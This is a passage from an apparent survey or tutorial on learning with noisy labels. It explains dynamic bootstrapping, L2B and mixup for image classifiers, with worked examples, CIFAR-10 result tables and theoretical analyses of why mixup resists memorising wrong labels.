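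After ten rounds of the two steps, each example's prediction weight is set to its probability of belonging to the mislabelled group, wᵢ = γ₁(ℓᵢ). The next pass trains on the hard or soft bootstrapping loss with these weights, and the fit starts again when the pass ends. The schedule does not need fine tuning. In runs that also used mixup, Arazo and colleagues refitted the mixture twice per pass or once every five passes without losing accuracy. In the same runs, using five or twenty rounds instead of ten changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

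### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit puts 60% of the examples in the clean group, with a = 1 and b = 9, and 40% in the mislabelled group, with a = 4 and b = 2. The densities are then 9(1 − ℓ)⁸ and 20ℓ³(1 − ℓ). Suppose also that the largest loss in the training set is 4.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01 on the given label.

| Probability on the given label | Loss | Rescaled loss ℓ | Clean density | Mislabelled density | w |
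|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 7.48 | 0.0002 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

The bottom row is the chicken with the label "dog". Its weight w is 0.4 × 1.25 / (0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.035) = 0.96, so the hard target is 0.96 chicken and 0.04 dog. Under standard training the pull towards "dog" would be 0.90. With this target it is 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, so a descent step slightly lowers the dog score. That raises the loss on the given label, which moves w closer to 1 at the next fit.

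The feedback can also work against the method. If the mixture stays fixed and the prediction for this picture moves independently of the others, the tipping point is a probability of about 0.14 for "dog". Below it, hard bootstrapping pushes the probability down. Above it, w is too small to stop the probability from rising, so the loss falls and the fit assigns the example to the clean group.

Soft bootstrapping with a fixed target has no such tipping point. It multiplies the standard gradient by 1 − w, which here leaves a pull towards "dog" of 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04. This pull is small but never changes sign. As the probability of "dog" rises, the loss falls and so does w. At a probability of 0.3, w is 0.18 and the pull is 0.57. The method only lowers the example's weight, and the reduction disappears as the network memorises the label.

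### Dynamic bootstrapping on CIFAR-10

Arazo and colleagues tested both versions without mixup, using the same network, schedule and noise as in their test of a fixed w. Each cell gives the best accuracy, then the last.

| Noise level | Standard training | Dynamic soft | Dynamic hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8% / 93.7% | 93.6% / 93.4% | 93.3% / 92.9% |
| 20% | 89.7% / 81.8% | 89.7% / 83.3% | 89.7% / 83.4% |
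| 50% | 84.8% / 55.9% | 84.8% / 57.0% | 84.8% / 65.0% |
| 80% | 67.8% / 25.3% | 67.8% / 27.8% | 71.7% / 64.2% |

At 80% noise, hard bootstrapping ends at 25.7% accuracy with a fixed w and 64.2% with w set for each example. The soft version ends at 27.8%, only 2.5 points above standard training. This is expected from the gradient argument, since soft blending only reduces the influence of suspect examples.

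Arazo and colleagues do not state whether the gradient also flows through the soft target, which would add an entropy penalty. This penalty would oppose a wrong label once the network is confident of the true class, but at 80% noise the network's predictions are at first spread over many classes. If the network has learned only the average pattern, with 0.28 on the true class and 0.08 on each of the others, the penalty outweighs the pull of the wrong label only when w is above about 0.97. Hard bootstrapping outweighs that pull when w is above 0.92, and soft bootstrapping with a fixed target never does. Soft bootstrapping's poor result is therefore compatible with either implementation.

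With hard bootstrapping alone, accuracy still falls after its peak, by 7.5 points at 80% noise and almost 20 points at 50%. A possible reason is the tipping point. Any mislabelled example that the network has partly fitted before the first estimate gets a low w, and the network then memorises it. All three methods have the same best accuracy at 20% noise, and likewise at 50%, probably because the networks peaked during or just after the 30 passes of standard training that they share.

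### Beta or Gaussian

The Gaussian, the standard choice for a mixture, is symmetric, so it fits poorly to clean losses crowded against zero. Arazo and colleagues compared Gaussian and beta mixtures on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, in runs that combined bootstrapping with mixup. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a higher w than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.98 for the beta mixture and 0.94 for the Gaussian. The last accuracy was 86.6% with the beta mixture and 83.5% with the Gaussian.

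That comparison covers only symmetric noise. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports that the beta mixture tends to produce flat distributions and fails when the noise is asymmetric, so it uses a Gaussian mixture, whose components can be much sharper. *LiNC* (2026) also uses a Gaussian mixture, combined with a trust score for each example.

Yang and colleagues separate the groups without fitting a mixture model. If the noise level is 40%, they treat the 60% of examples with the lowest losses as clean. This avoids choosing a shape for the loss distributions, but it requires a good estimate of the noise level.

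### Where the estimate goes wrong

A two-group mixture model fits two groups even when only one exists. On perfectly labelled data, Arazo and colleagues found that the fit puts almost all examples in the clean group but misplaces a few. The network then trains on those few partly using its own predictions, which are sometimes wrong. In the table, this lowers last accuracy by 0.8 points at 0% noise, a small loss if some of the labels are likely to be wrong.

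Clean examples that are hard to classify are a more serious problem. In the worked example, a correctly labelled dog that the network classifies as a chicken, with a probability of 0.1 for dog, gets the same w of 0.96 as the mislabelled chicken, so training strengthens the mistake.

Clean and mislabelled examples are even harder to tell apart when the noise depends on the input, because annotators make most of their errors on ambiguous images. In *Bootstrapping the Relationship Between Images and Their Clean and Noisy Labels*, Smart and Carneiro (2022) call loss-based separation brittle because hard clean examples and mislabelled ones can differ only subtly early in training. They also warn that choosing the most confident predictions favours easy classes and examples whose labels were already correct. To avoid this, they choose confident examples separately for each combination of given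 and predicted class.

The method also relies on the network learning the true classes before the errors, and systematic errors break this assumption. If annotators often label deer as horses, that is a pattern shared by many examples, which the network can learn as early as the correct one. Li and colleagues found that with 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a network had already overfitted after ten passes of standard training. Most of the rescaled losses were close to zero, so the mixture could not separate the groups. They now reward the network for uncertain predictions during these first passes by subtracting the entropy from the loss, which spreads the losses out again. (This is the opposite of the entropy penalty in soft bootstrapping.)

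Arazo and colleagues had the same difficulty with the real label errors in Clothing1M, where a pretrained network fitted the wrong labels after a single pass of fine-tuning. They attribute this to the structure of the errors and the small learning rate.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tests Co-teaching, in which two networks each select low-loss examples for the other, on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, with 20% input-dependent noise. Co-teaching discarded every clean example from two classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes fell to zero. DISC, which selects examples by the network's confidence, did the same to one class. The network had fitted wrong labels early, which lowered its confidence in the right ones. These methods drop suspect examples instead of blending their labels, but dynamic bootstrapping could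 make the same error, since a high loss on a clean example gives it a high w.

Errors in the estimate also reinforce themselves. Li and colleagues note that once a mislabelled example is put in the clean group, the network fits its label, so its loss falls and it stays there. They therefore train two networks and use the mixture fitted to one network's losses to divide the data for the other. The two networks tend to make different mistakes because they start from different random weights and see different batches.

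For each example that the other network's mixture considers probably clean, they blend the given label with the network's predicted probabilities, using that mixture's estimate as w. They then sharpen the result by squaring each entry and rescaling, which turns a target of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. The sharpened target lies between the soft and hard versions. If the estimate of w is above one half, they drop the label altogether and train on the two networks' averaged prediction. (At 90% noise, they drop it when w is above 0.4.)

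### Learning the weights from clean examples

A loss-based w measures only how suspicious the label is. It carries no information about whether the prediction is any better. Albert (2023), in *Is Your Noise Correction Noisy*, addresses this without clean data by giving less weight to corrected labels in which the network has little confidence. Zhou and colleagues instead learn the weights from a small set of examples with correct labels. Their method, L2B (learning to bootstrap), gives every example two weights, u for the loss against the given label y and v for the loss against the predicted class z. The example's total loss is

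u × (cross-entropy with y) + v × (cross-entropy with z)

The L2B loss equals (u + v) times the hard bootstrapping loss with w = v/(u + v). The ratio of u to v therefore sets the blend, and their sum sets the example's influence. When both the label and the prediction seem wrong, L2B can make both weights small, whereas dynamic bootstrapping has to give substantial weight to at least one of them.

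At each update, L2B uses a trial step to compute how a small step on each of the two losses would change the loss on a batch of clean images. To a first approximation, the change depends on the dot product of two gradients, one from the training example and one from the clean images. If the dot product is positive, a step on that loss also reduces the loss on the clean images. L2B sets the weight in proportion to the dot product, or to zero if the dot product is negative. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 across the batch and uses them to take the real step.

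Zhou and colleagues tested L2B on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1,000 clean images and compared each method's best accuracy. At 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, L2B reached 64.5%, against 44.4% for standard training and 45.8% for a fixed w of 0.2. An earlier method that uses clean images to weight the given labels, but does not use predictions, reached 55.6%. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, L2B reached 88.5% and the earlier method 85.3%.

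They also removed parts of the method on CIFAR-100 to see which ones matter:

| Weights | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| Predictions only (u = 0) | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Given labels only (v = 0) | 63.2% | 57.5% |
| Both, with u + v = 1 | 64.8% | 59.1% |
| Both, unconstrained | 71.8% | 67.3% |

Training on predictions alone is worse than standard training, as confirmation bias would suggest. Most of the gain comes from removing the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which lets examples differ in influence. However, the size of this gain is uncertain. The version that uses only the given labels should be essentially the same as the earlier weighting method, but at 20% noise Zhou and colleagues report 63.2% for this version and 67.8% for the earlier method. Differences in training may also account for part of the gap between the other rows.

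The clean images also help with systematic errors, because their labels do not share the annotators' habits and can expose a wrong pattern the network has already learned. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, L2B reached 91.8% accuracy, against 87.2% for the method of Arazo and colleagues, which in this comparison included mixup but used no clean images.

The method of rescaling the weights that worked best on CIFAR-100 made training unstable on a set of skin-lesion photographs, where passing the weights through a sigmoid or softmax function gave steadier results.

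Mao, Peng and Gu (2026), in *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, also learn two weights per example from 1,000 clean images. They contrast this with methods whose weights must sum to 1 and cite L2B as one of them, although L2B's weights have no such constraint. Their new step is to use the weights differently in different parts of training. The sum of the two controls a modified form of mixup. The prediction's weight alone controls a term that draws images with the same predicted class together in the network's internal representation, so that a wrong label cannot pull unlike images together.

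On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 96.4% accuracy at 20% symmetric noise and 96.0% at 50%. Averaged over these two levels, a version with a single combined weight reached 92.1%, and one with separate weights but without the representation term reached 94.3%. The second version also included the modified mixup, so the difference between the two versions cannot be attributed to separate weights alone.

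In tests by Mao and colleagues at 90% noise, L2B reached 76.2% and the new method reached 88.2%, slightly below the best competing method at 89.4%. They attribute the shortfall to their weights, because the average weight on the mixed examples fell to its minimum of 0.1 and the network almost stopped learning from them.

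## Mixup: training on blended pairs of examples

Every form of bootstrapping leaves the input unchanged and corrects the target with the network's own prediction, so it depends on that prediction being right. Mixup uses neither predictions nor an estimate of which labels are wrong. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed it in *mixup* (2017) as a general way to train networks, and reported resistance to wrong labels as one of several benefits. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, it cut the test error at the end of training from 73.9% to 30.9%.

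### The procedure

Take two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), with the labels as one-hot vectors, and draw a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1. The network then trains on one new example:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With images, this averages the two pictures pixel by pixel, so the result looks like one photograph printed over another. If the first picture is a chicken, the second a cat and λ is 0.7, the target is 0.7 for chicken, 0.3 for cat and 0 for dog. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss is 0.7 times the cross-entropy with "chicken" plus 0.3 times the cross-entropy with "cat", both computed from the network's prediction on the blended picture.

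Zhang and colleagues load one batch, shuffle a copy of it and blend the two with a single λ. This takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computation. Blending three or more examples gave no further gain, and blending only examples with the same label did not match mixup's gains.

*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods closely related to mixup. SMOTE, an older method for datasets with a rare class, interpolates between examples of that class and their nearest neighbours. Between-Class learning, which appeared at about the same time as mixup, blends two sounds into a new training example.

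Mixup is based on vicinal risk minimisation. Standard training minimises the average loss at the training points, which doesn't specify how the network should behave between them. Vicinal risk minimisation instead averages the loss over a neighbourhood of each point, such as copies with a little random noise added. Training on mirrored or slightly rotated photographs follows the same principle, but it requires knowing which changes preserve the class. In mixup, the neighbourhood of a point consists of the straight lines from it to every other training point, and the label changes in proportion along each line. This encourages predictions to change linearly between examples.

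### Choosing the mixup strength

The mixing ratio λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α − 1) (1 − λ)^(α − 1). The distribution is symmetric around one half, with variance 1/(4(2α + 1)), so a larger α keeps λ closer to one half.

| α | Average share of the dominant image | Chance that λ is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 6% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% |
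| 8 | 60% | 57% |
| 32 | 55% | 89% |

At α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, λ approaches either 0 or 1 and mixup becomes standard training. As α grows without limit, the blend of every pair approaches half and half.

The best α depends on the data. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the error and that large values made the network underfit. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, they used α = 1 and cut the test error of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%. When some of the labels were wrong, the best values were 8 and 32. They observed throughout that a larger α raises the training error and narrows the gap between training and test error. This trade-off is more attractive when many of the training labels are wrong.

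### Why a wrong label is harder to memorise

In standard training, an image of a chicken mislabelled "dog" keeps that label on every pass. The network can fit it by raising the dog score in a small region around that one input, leaving its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. No other training example lies in that region, so the rest of the data does nothing to correct the error.

With mixup at α = 32, the network hardly ever trains on the picture alone, but on the picture at about half strength, blended with a different partner each time. Each blend lies about halfway to the partner, far outside the bump, so the bump no longer reduces the loss. To fit the wrong label, the network would have to detect this particular chicken under any partner and assign about half of the probability to "dog" each time.

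The network also cannot memorise the blends one by one, because the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, and 200 passes through the data cover less than 1% of them. The general look of a chicken recurs in thousands of pictures, so the network gets much more practice recognising it in a blend. This explanation is a hypothesis from Zhang and colleagues, who expected interpolations between real examples to be easier to learn than interpolations that involve random labels.

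*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) makes the argument more precise by rearranging the loss. Because the loss is linear in the labels, averaging it over λ gives the same result as keeping one whole label and blending only the input, provided λ is then drawn from Beta(α + 1, α). The picture that supplies the label makes up (α + 1)/(2α + 1) of the blend on average, which is 67% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 32. In effect, mixup keeps the wrong label "dog" whole and attaches it to inputs that, at α = 32, are on average only about half the chicken picture.

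This protection relies on the model being able to form bumps in the first place. For a linear model, the error on a blend is the same blend of the two separate errors. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, use this to show that with squared error the mixup loss equals

(1 − 2c) × (standard loss) + 2c × (average error)²

where c is the average of λ(1 − λ). The best linear fit with an intercept already has an average error of zero, so mixup and standard training arrive at the same solution and fit wrong labels equally closely. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, had proved the same result. Hanselle and colleagues add that it can fail as soon as the loss is cross-entropy or the model is nonlinear in its input.

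### Harder, but still possible

Mixup does not rule out memorisation. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the classifier that minimises the mixup loss when the model is flexible enough. This classifier still reproduces every training label as given, unless some example is an exact blend of two others and at least one of those two has a different label from it. Photographs are almost never exact blends of one another, and the theorem holds whether or not the labels are correct. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a ResNet-18 trained with α = 1,024 came within 1% of standard training's accuracy on the original training images. A solution that fits the wrong labels therefore exists, and mixup only makes it harder for training to find.

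They also built a small example in which mixup overrides a label. Three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with labels A, B and A. An equal blend of the two outer points lands on the middle one and carries the label A. If every blend is equal, two of the nine ordered pairs put A at the middle point and one, the middle point paired with itself, puts B there, so the best prediction at that point is A with probability two thirds. A network trained on these points gave the middle one a probability of 0.156 for A at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128.

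Chidambaram and colleagues present this as a failure because the label B is correct. If B had been an annotator's mistake, the same behaviour would have corrected it. Mixup favours the label implied by the surrounding examples, whether the exception is genuine or a labelling error.

Measuring memorisation directly gives a similar result. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network to predict random labels for CIFAR-100 images alongside the true classes, with mixup applied to both. A larger α lowered accuracy on the random labels, but memorisation was still substantial at α = 10. Mixup's protection against memorisation can also weaken when training continues for very long, as *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) discusses.

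### Clean and mislabelled partners

Mixup pairs examples regardless of whether their labels are correct. At a noise level of 80% by the first convention, 72% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Both labels are correct in 0.28² ≈ 8% of pairs, exactly one is correct in 2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 40%, and both are wrong in the remaining 52%.

| Noise level | Labels actually wrong | Both clean | One clean | Both wrong |
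|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 40% | 52% |

Arazo and colleagues argue that pairing a clean example with a mislabelled one gives a more representative loss to train on. At 80% noise, 72% of the targets in standard training are entirely wrong, compared with 52% under mixup. Correct labels receive 28% of the target weight on average in both cases, so mixup spreads them over more training steps without adding any.

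Pairs with two wrong labels can also be useful, because the wrong label of one picture can be the true class of the other. If a chicken labelled "cat" is blended equally with a cat labelled "dog", half of the target is "cat", and the picture contains a cat. With ten equally common classes, this happens in at least one direction in about 19% of such pairs, compared with only 2% with a hundred classes.

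The signal in this group is weak, and on average it is misleading. In a half-and-half blend of two different classes, each true class receives about 5.6% of the target weight and each of the other eight receives 11.1%. That is still better than a mislabelled picture on its own, whose true class receives nothing. (Correcting the labels before blending them would shrink this group, which is one reason to combine mixup with bootstrapping.)

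Averaged over all pairs, the mixed targets still give the true classes the most weight. At 80% noise, the target for an even blend of a cat and a chicken averages 18% for each of those two classes and 8% for each of the others. A network that learns only this average ranks the two true classes first.

### The test on corrupted labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and left the test labels intact. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after passes 100 and 150. They compared mixup, dropout and the two together. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training and was then considered the best defence against corrupted labels. They tried mixup with α = 1, 2, 8 and 32, and dropout with between 50% and 90% of the units switched off.

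The table gives the best setting for each method, with errors in per cent. The last two columns show the final training error separately for the labels left intact and the random ones. A low error on the random labels means the network memorised them.

| Noise level | Method | Best test error | Last test error | Intact training labels | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Standard training | 12.7 | 16.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
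| 20% | Dropout (0.7) | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.26 | 83.55 |
| 20% | Mixup (α = 8) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.27 | 86.32 |
| 20% | Both (α = 4, 0.1) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.92 | 85.02 |
| 50% | Standard training | 18.8 | 44.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50% | Dropout (0.8) | 14.1 | 15.5 | 12.71 | 86.98 |
| 50% | Mixup (α = 32) | 11.3 | 12.7 | 5.84 | 85.71 |
| 50% | Both (α = 8, 0.3) | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.56 | 87.90 |
| 80% | Standard training | 36.5 | 73.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
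| 80% | Dropout (0.8) | 30.9 | 35.1 | 29.84 | 86.37 |
| 80% | Mixup (α = 32) | 25.3 | 30.9 | 18.92 | 85.44 |
| 80% | Both (α = 8, 0.3) | 24.0 | 24.8 | 19.70 | 87.67 |

Standard training memorised more than 99% of the random labels at every noise level. With mixup, the error on those labels stayed near 85%. A network that ignored them would have an error of about 90%, because a label drawn at random from ten classes matches any prediction about a tenth of the time. By that measure, the mixup networks memorised only about 5% of the random labels.

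At 20% noise, mixup's best test error is 5.9%, close to the 5.6% that standard training reached with clean labels. At 80% noise, mixup's best error is much further above that figure, and its test error rises by 5.6 points after the best pass. It also misclassifies 19% of the training images whose labels are intact, although dropout does worse, at 30%. With both methods, the rise at 80% noise is only 0.8 points, so dropout removes most of the memorisation that mixup allows.

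Mixup also did better here than bootstrapping alone. Its last accuracy was 93.6%, 87.3% and 69.1% at the three noise levels, against 83.4%, 65.0% and 64.2% for the dynamic hard bootstrapping of Arazo and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differ, though the network is the same. It also favours mixup, because the best α changes with the noise level and someone with only noisy data would have to guess it.

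### Derivative penalties

Several theoretical accounts describe mixup as standard training with extra penalties. The version by Zhang, Deng and colleagues is simplest with two classes, where the network has a single score f(x), p is the probability it implies, and y is 0 or 1. Starting from the rearranged loss, in which the label stays whole and the input moves towards a random training input r, they expand the loss around the original input x up to second order. The result is

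mixup loss ≈ standard loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

Each term is an average over the training examples x and partners r:

R₁ = E[1 − λ] × average of (p − y) ∇f · (r − x)

R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] × average of p(1 − p) (∇f · (r − x))²

R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] × average of (p − y) (r − x)ᵀ ∇²f (r − x)

Here ∇f is the slope of the score with respect to the input and ∇²f is its curvature. R₂ penalises steep slopes in the directions of other training examples. R₃ is the term most directly related to memorisation. Suppose f is the dog score and the chicken image is labelled "dog", so that y = 1 while p is still about 0.1. Fitting this label with a local bump in f makes f curve downwards around x. Both (p − y) and the curvature are then negative, so R₃ is positive and adds to the loss.

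This explanation of label noise has two weaknesses. First, the expansion is accurate only for small changes to the input, but at α = 32 the input moves about halfway to its partner. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate and true losses matched closely, but they used simple models on a small two-dimensional dataset. Second, networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere and R₃ vanishes. *MixupE* (2022) extends the analysis to show that mixup regularises directional derivatives of every order, which suggests that a second-order formula misses part of the effect.

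Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the penalties to derive bounds on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. For generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, the bound grows with the number of dimensions the data occupy instead of the full number of input dimensions. The result concerns overfitting in general and assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. If the training labels are noisy, it therefore limits the loss on equally noisy test labels but gives little information about accuracy on the true classes.

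### Softened labels

Carratino and colleagues rewrite mixup as standard training on altered data with random noise added. Let θ̄ be the average share of the dominant image, as in the table of mixup strengths, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average input and label. Each example becomes

x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄) and ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ)

so inputs and labels both shrink towards their averages. The noise added to them has a mean of zero, and the noise in the input is correlated with the noise in the label.

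The shrunken label is a form of label smoothing, which moves a little of the target from the labelled class to the others. With ten equally common classes, the labelled class keeps 0.775 of the target at α = 1 and about 0.6 at α = 32. Training therefore stops pushing the network towards a wrong label well before the network becomes certain of it. But the wrong class still has the largest share, so a network that fits these targets exactly predicts the wrong class, as happens with hard bootstrapping when w is below one half.

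Softening may matter more through its effect on the slope penalty. In Carratino and colleagues' analysis, this penalty pushes the network's slopes towards those of a linear model fitted to the data, and it disappears wherever the network is nearly certain. The factor p(1 − p) in R₂ has the same effect. Softened labels keep the network from becoming certain, so the penalty stays active even on examples that are easy to fit.

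El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) give a probabilistic account of mixup in *Mixup Regularization*. They keep the two inputs separate and combine the network's predictions for them by raising the probabilities to the powers λ and 1 − λ, multiplying them and rescaling. For a classifier, this is the same as averaging the two sets of scores with weights λ and 1 − λ. If the scores are linear in the input, averaging the inputs gives the same result, so ordinary mixup is a special case. On this view, mixup trains the network to respond to a blended input as if it had combined its predictions for the two originals.

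The fused version improved uncertainty estimates on tabular data and stock prices. It would probably protect less against wrong labels than ordinary mixup, because the network again processes each original input on its own, so a narrow bump around a mislabelled example would lower the loss. El-Laham and colleagues did not test this in their main experiments. The main experiments of Carratino and colleagues and of Zhang, Deng and colleagues also use clean labels, so the evidence on memorisation comes from tests like the one with corrupted labels rather than from the theory.

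### Mixing inputs alone and softening labels alone

Mixup both blends inputs and softens labels, and one of the two might be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and the same network as before. They ran every variant with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. The figures are median test errors over the last ten passes, in per cent.

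| Variant | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixup with one of the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Inputs blended, label of the closer image | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Inputs blended within one class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Label smoothing alone (0.1) | 5.33 | 5.17 |
| Inputs blended, with label smoothing (0.2) | 4.98 | 5.06 |
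| Random noise added to inputs (0.05) | 5.53 | 5.04 |

At the lower weight decay, blending inputs alone improves on standard training by about a third of a point and label smoothing alone by a fifth. Combining the two gains about half a point, while mixup gains 1.3 points. Mixup differs from the combination in tying the target to the proportions of the blend, whereas label smoothing softens every target by the same amount regardless of the input. This fits Carratino and colleagues' emphasis on the correlation between input noise and label noise.

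The paired examples also need to be unlike each other. Restricting mixup to near neighbours, whose blends stay close to the original input, loses more than half of the gain. Stronger weight decay hurts mixup more than any other variant except the one that blends inputs but uses a single label. This suggests that mixup already regularises the network strongly.

Blending the network's internal representations worked nearly as well as blending pixels when done early in the network, with an error of 4.44% at the first block. Blending at the fourth block gave an error of 5.95%, worse than standard training.

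Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with corrupted labels, and the ranking could change there. Label smoothing alone leaves each mislabelled picture intact and still gives the wrong class the highest target probability, so a bump would still fit it. Blending inputs while keeping one whole label removes the original picture from most training steps. The argument about bumps therefore implies that input blending accounts for most of the resistance to wrong labels, but these runs do not test this.

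## When mixup stops protecting against wrong labels

Two tests of mixup on CIFAR-10, with the same network and the same kind of noise, ended more than twenty percentage points apart in accuracy. At 80% noise and α = 32, Zhang and colleagues finished training at 69.1%. Arazo and colleagues reran the method in 2019 and finished at 46.7%. The two groups' results for standard training at this noise level agree to within 0.2 points.

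| Noise level | Standard, Zhang and colleagues | Standard, Arazo and colleagues | Mixup, Zhang and colleagues | Mixup, Arazo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.2% / 55.4% | 79.8% / 58.4% | 88.7% / 87.3% | 87.1% / 77.6% |
| 80% | 63.5% / 26.1% | 63.3% / 26.3% | 74.7% / 69.1% | 71.6% / 46.7% |

The mixup peaks at 80% noise are only three points apart, so the networks learned the general pattern about equally well. But after peaking, they lost 5.6 points in one test and 24.9 in the other.

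### The training schedule

Both groups started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten twice. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and cut the rate after epochs 100 and 150. Arazo and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and cut it after epochs 100 and 250. The only difference between the schedules was that Arazo and colleagues trained at 0.01 for 150 epochs instead of 50.

The extra passes came when the learning rate was low, which is when networks are most prone to memorise. Zhang and colleagues saw standard training begin to fit the random labels once the learning rate was small, and Arazo and colleagues remark that mixup with a high learning rate helps to prevent this. A longer schedule would hardly affect standard training, which had already fitted over 99% of the random labels in 200 passes. The mixup network had far more left to memorise, because it matched only about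 15% of them, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The schedule is a likely cause of the discrepancy, but neither group tried mixup on the other's schedule, their code differs, and the published figures do not show how much the results vary between runs.

### Label errors that mixing creates

Mixup also adds label errors, even when every original label is right. A blend can belong to a class other than the two being mixed, a problem called manifold intrusion. For example, a 3 laid over a 6 on a pocket calculator display makes an 8, but mixup labels it part 3 and part 6. The true class may also fail to change in proportion to λ. If a chicken image is blended with a faint cat at λ = 0.7, most people may see only a chicken, but the target still gives the cat 0.3.

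In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang, Guo and Mao bound how often such errors occur. Let fⱼ(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class j, and let x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′ be the blend. Mixup gives class j the probability λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′), whereas the true probability is fⱼ(x̃). Draw one label from each distribution. Their Theorem 5.1 then gives

P(the labels differ) ≥ TV ≥ ½ maxⱼ |fⱼ(x̃) − [λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′)]|

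TV is the total variation distance, half the sum over classes of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The printed formula swaps λ and 1 − λ, so this version follows the paper's definition of the blend instead. For the calculator digits, TV is 1, so the label is certainly wrong. If 95% of people would call the other blend a chicken and 5% a cat, TV is 0.25. The right-hand side is zero for every blend only if the class probabilities change linearly between inputs.

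The bound can fail because the paper defines each label as the most likely class instead of a random draw. The distributions for the chicken and the cat both have chicken as the most likely class, so the two labels always agree, even though TV is 0.25.

It is unclear how much harm these errors do. Chidambaram and colleagues made near-equal blends from a fifth of each dataset and measured the distance from the blends to the nearest training image of any class other than the two blended. The smallest distance was 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, large enough for a deep network to fit both the blend and the image. Blends are therefore unlikely to conflict directly with real images, though a blend can resemble a class without being close to any one image of it.

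Labels that don't match the proportions of the blend also seem fairly harmless. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, blended CIFAR-10 images with λ between 0.5 and 1 and chose the label's share separately. They drew it at random from the same range, set it to 1.5 − λ, or fixed the two shares at 0.7 and 0.8. These variants did about as well as ordinary mixup, or better. The dominant image kept at least half of the label in every variant.

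### Error that falls and then rises

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that networks learn the clean pattern first and fit the errors from mixing later, as they do with other label noise. They analyse regression, where the target is a number. Let f be the true function and Z the mixed target minus f(x̃), where x̃ is the mixed input. If f(x) = x², an equal blend of the points 0 and 2 has the input 1 and the target 2, but the true value is 1, so Z = 1. For a function whose curvature is at least ρ, Z is at least (ρ/2)λ(1 − λ)‖x − x′‖². This lower bound is largest for equal blends of distant points.

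Their model computes fixed random features of the input and learns one weight for each by gradient descent, with more mixed examples than weights. Theorem 5.2 bounds the expected squared error Rₜ on new data after training for time t:

Rₜ − R* ≤ C₁ Σₖ [(ξₖ² + θₖ*²) e^(−2ημₖt) + (C₂/μₖ)(1 − e^(−ημₖt))²] + constant

Here θ* are the weights that fit the true values at the blended inputs, R* is their error on new data, and ξₖ² is the variance of the starting weights. The learning rate is η, and μₖ determines how fast the model learns in direction k. C₁ and C₂ are upper bounds on the size of the features and on Z², respectively. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model approaches θ*, and the second grows as it fits the errors.

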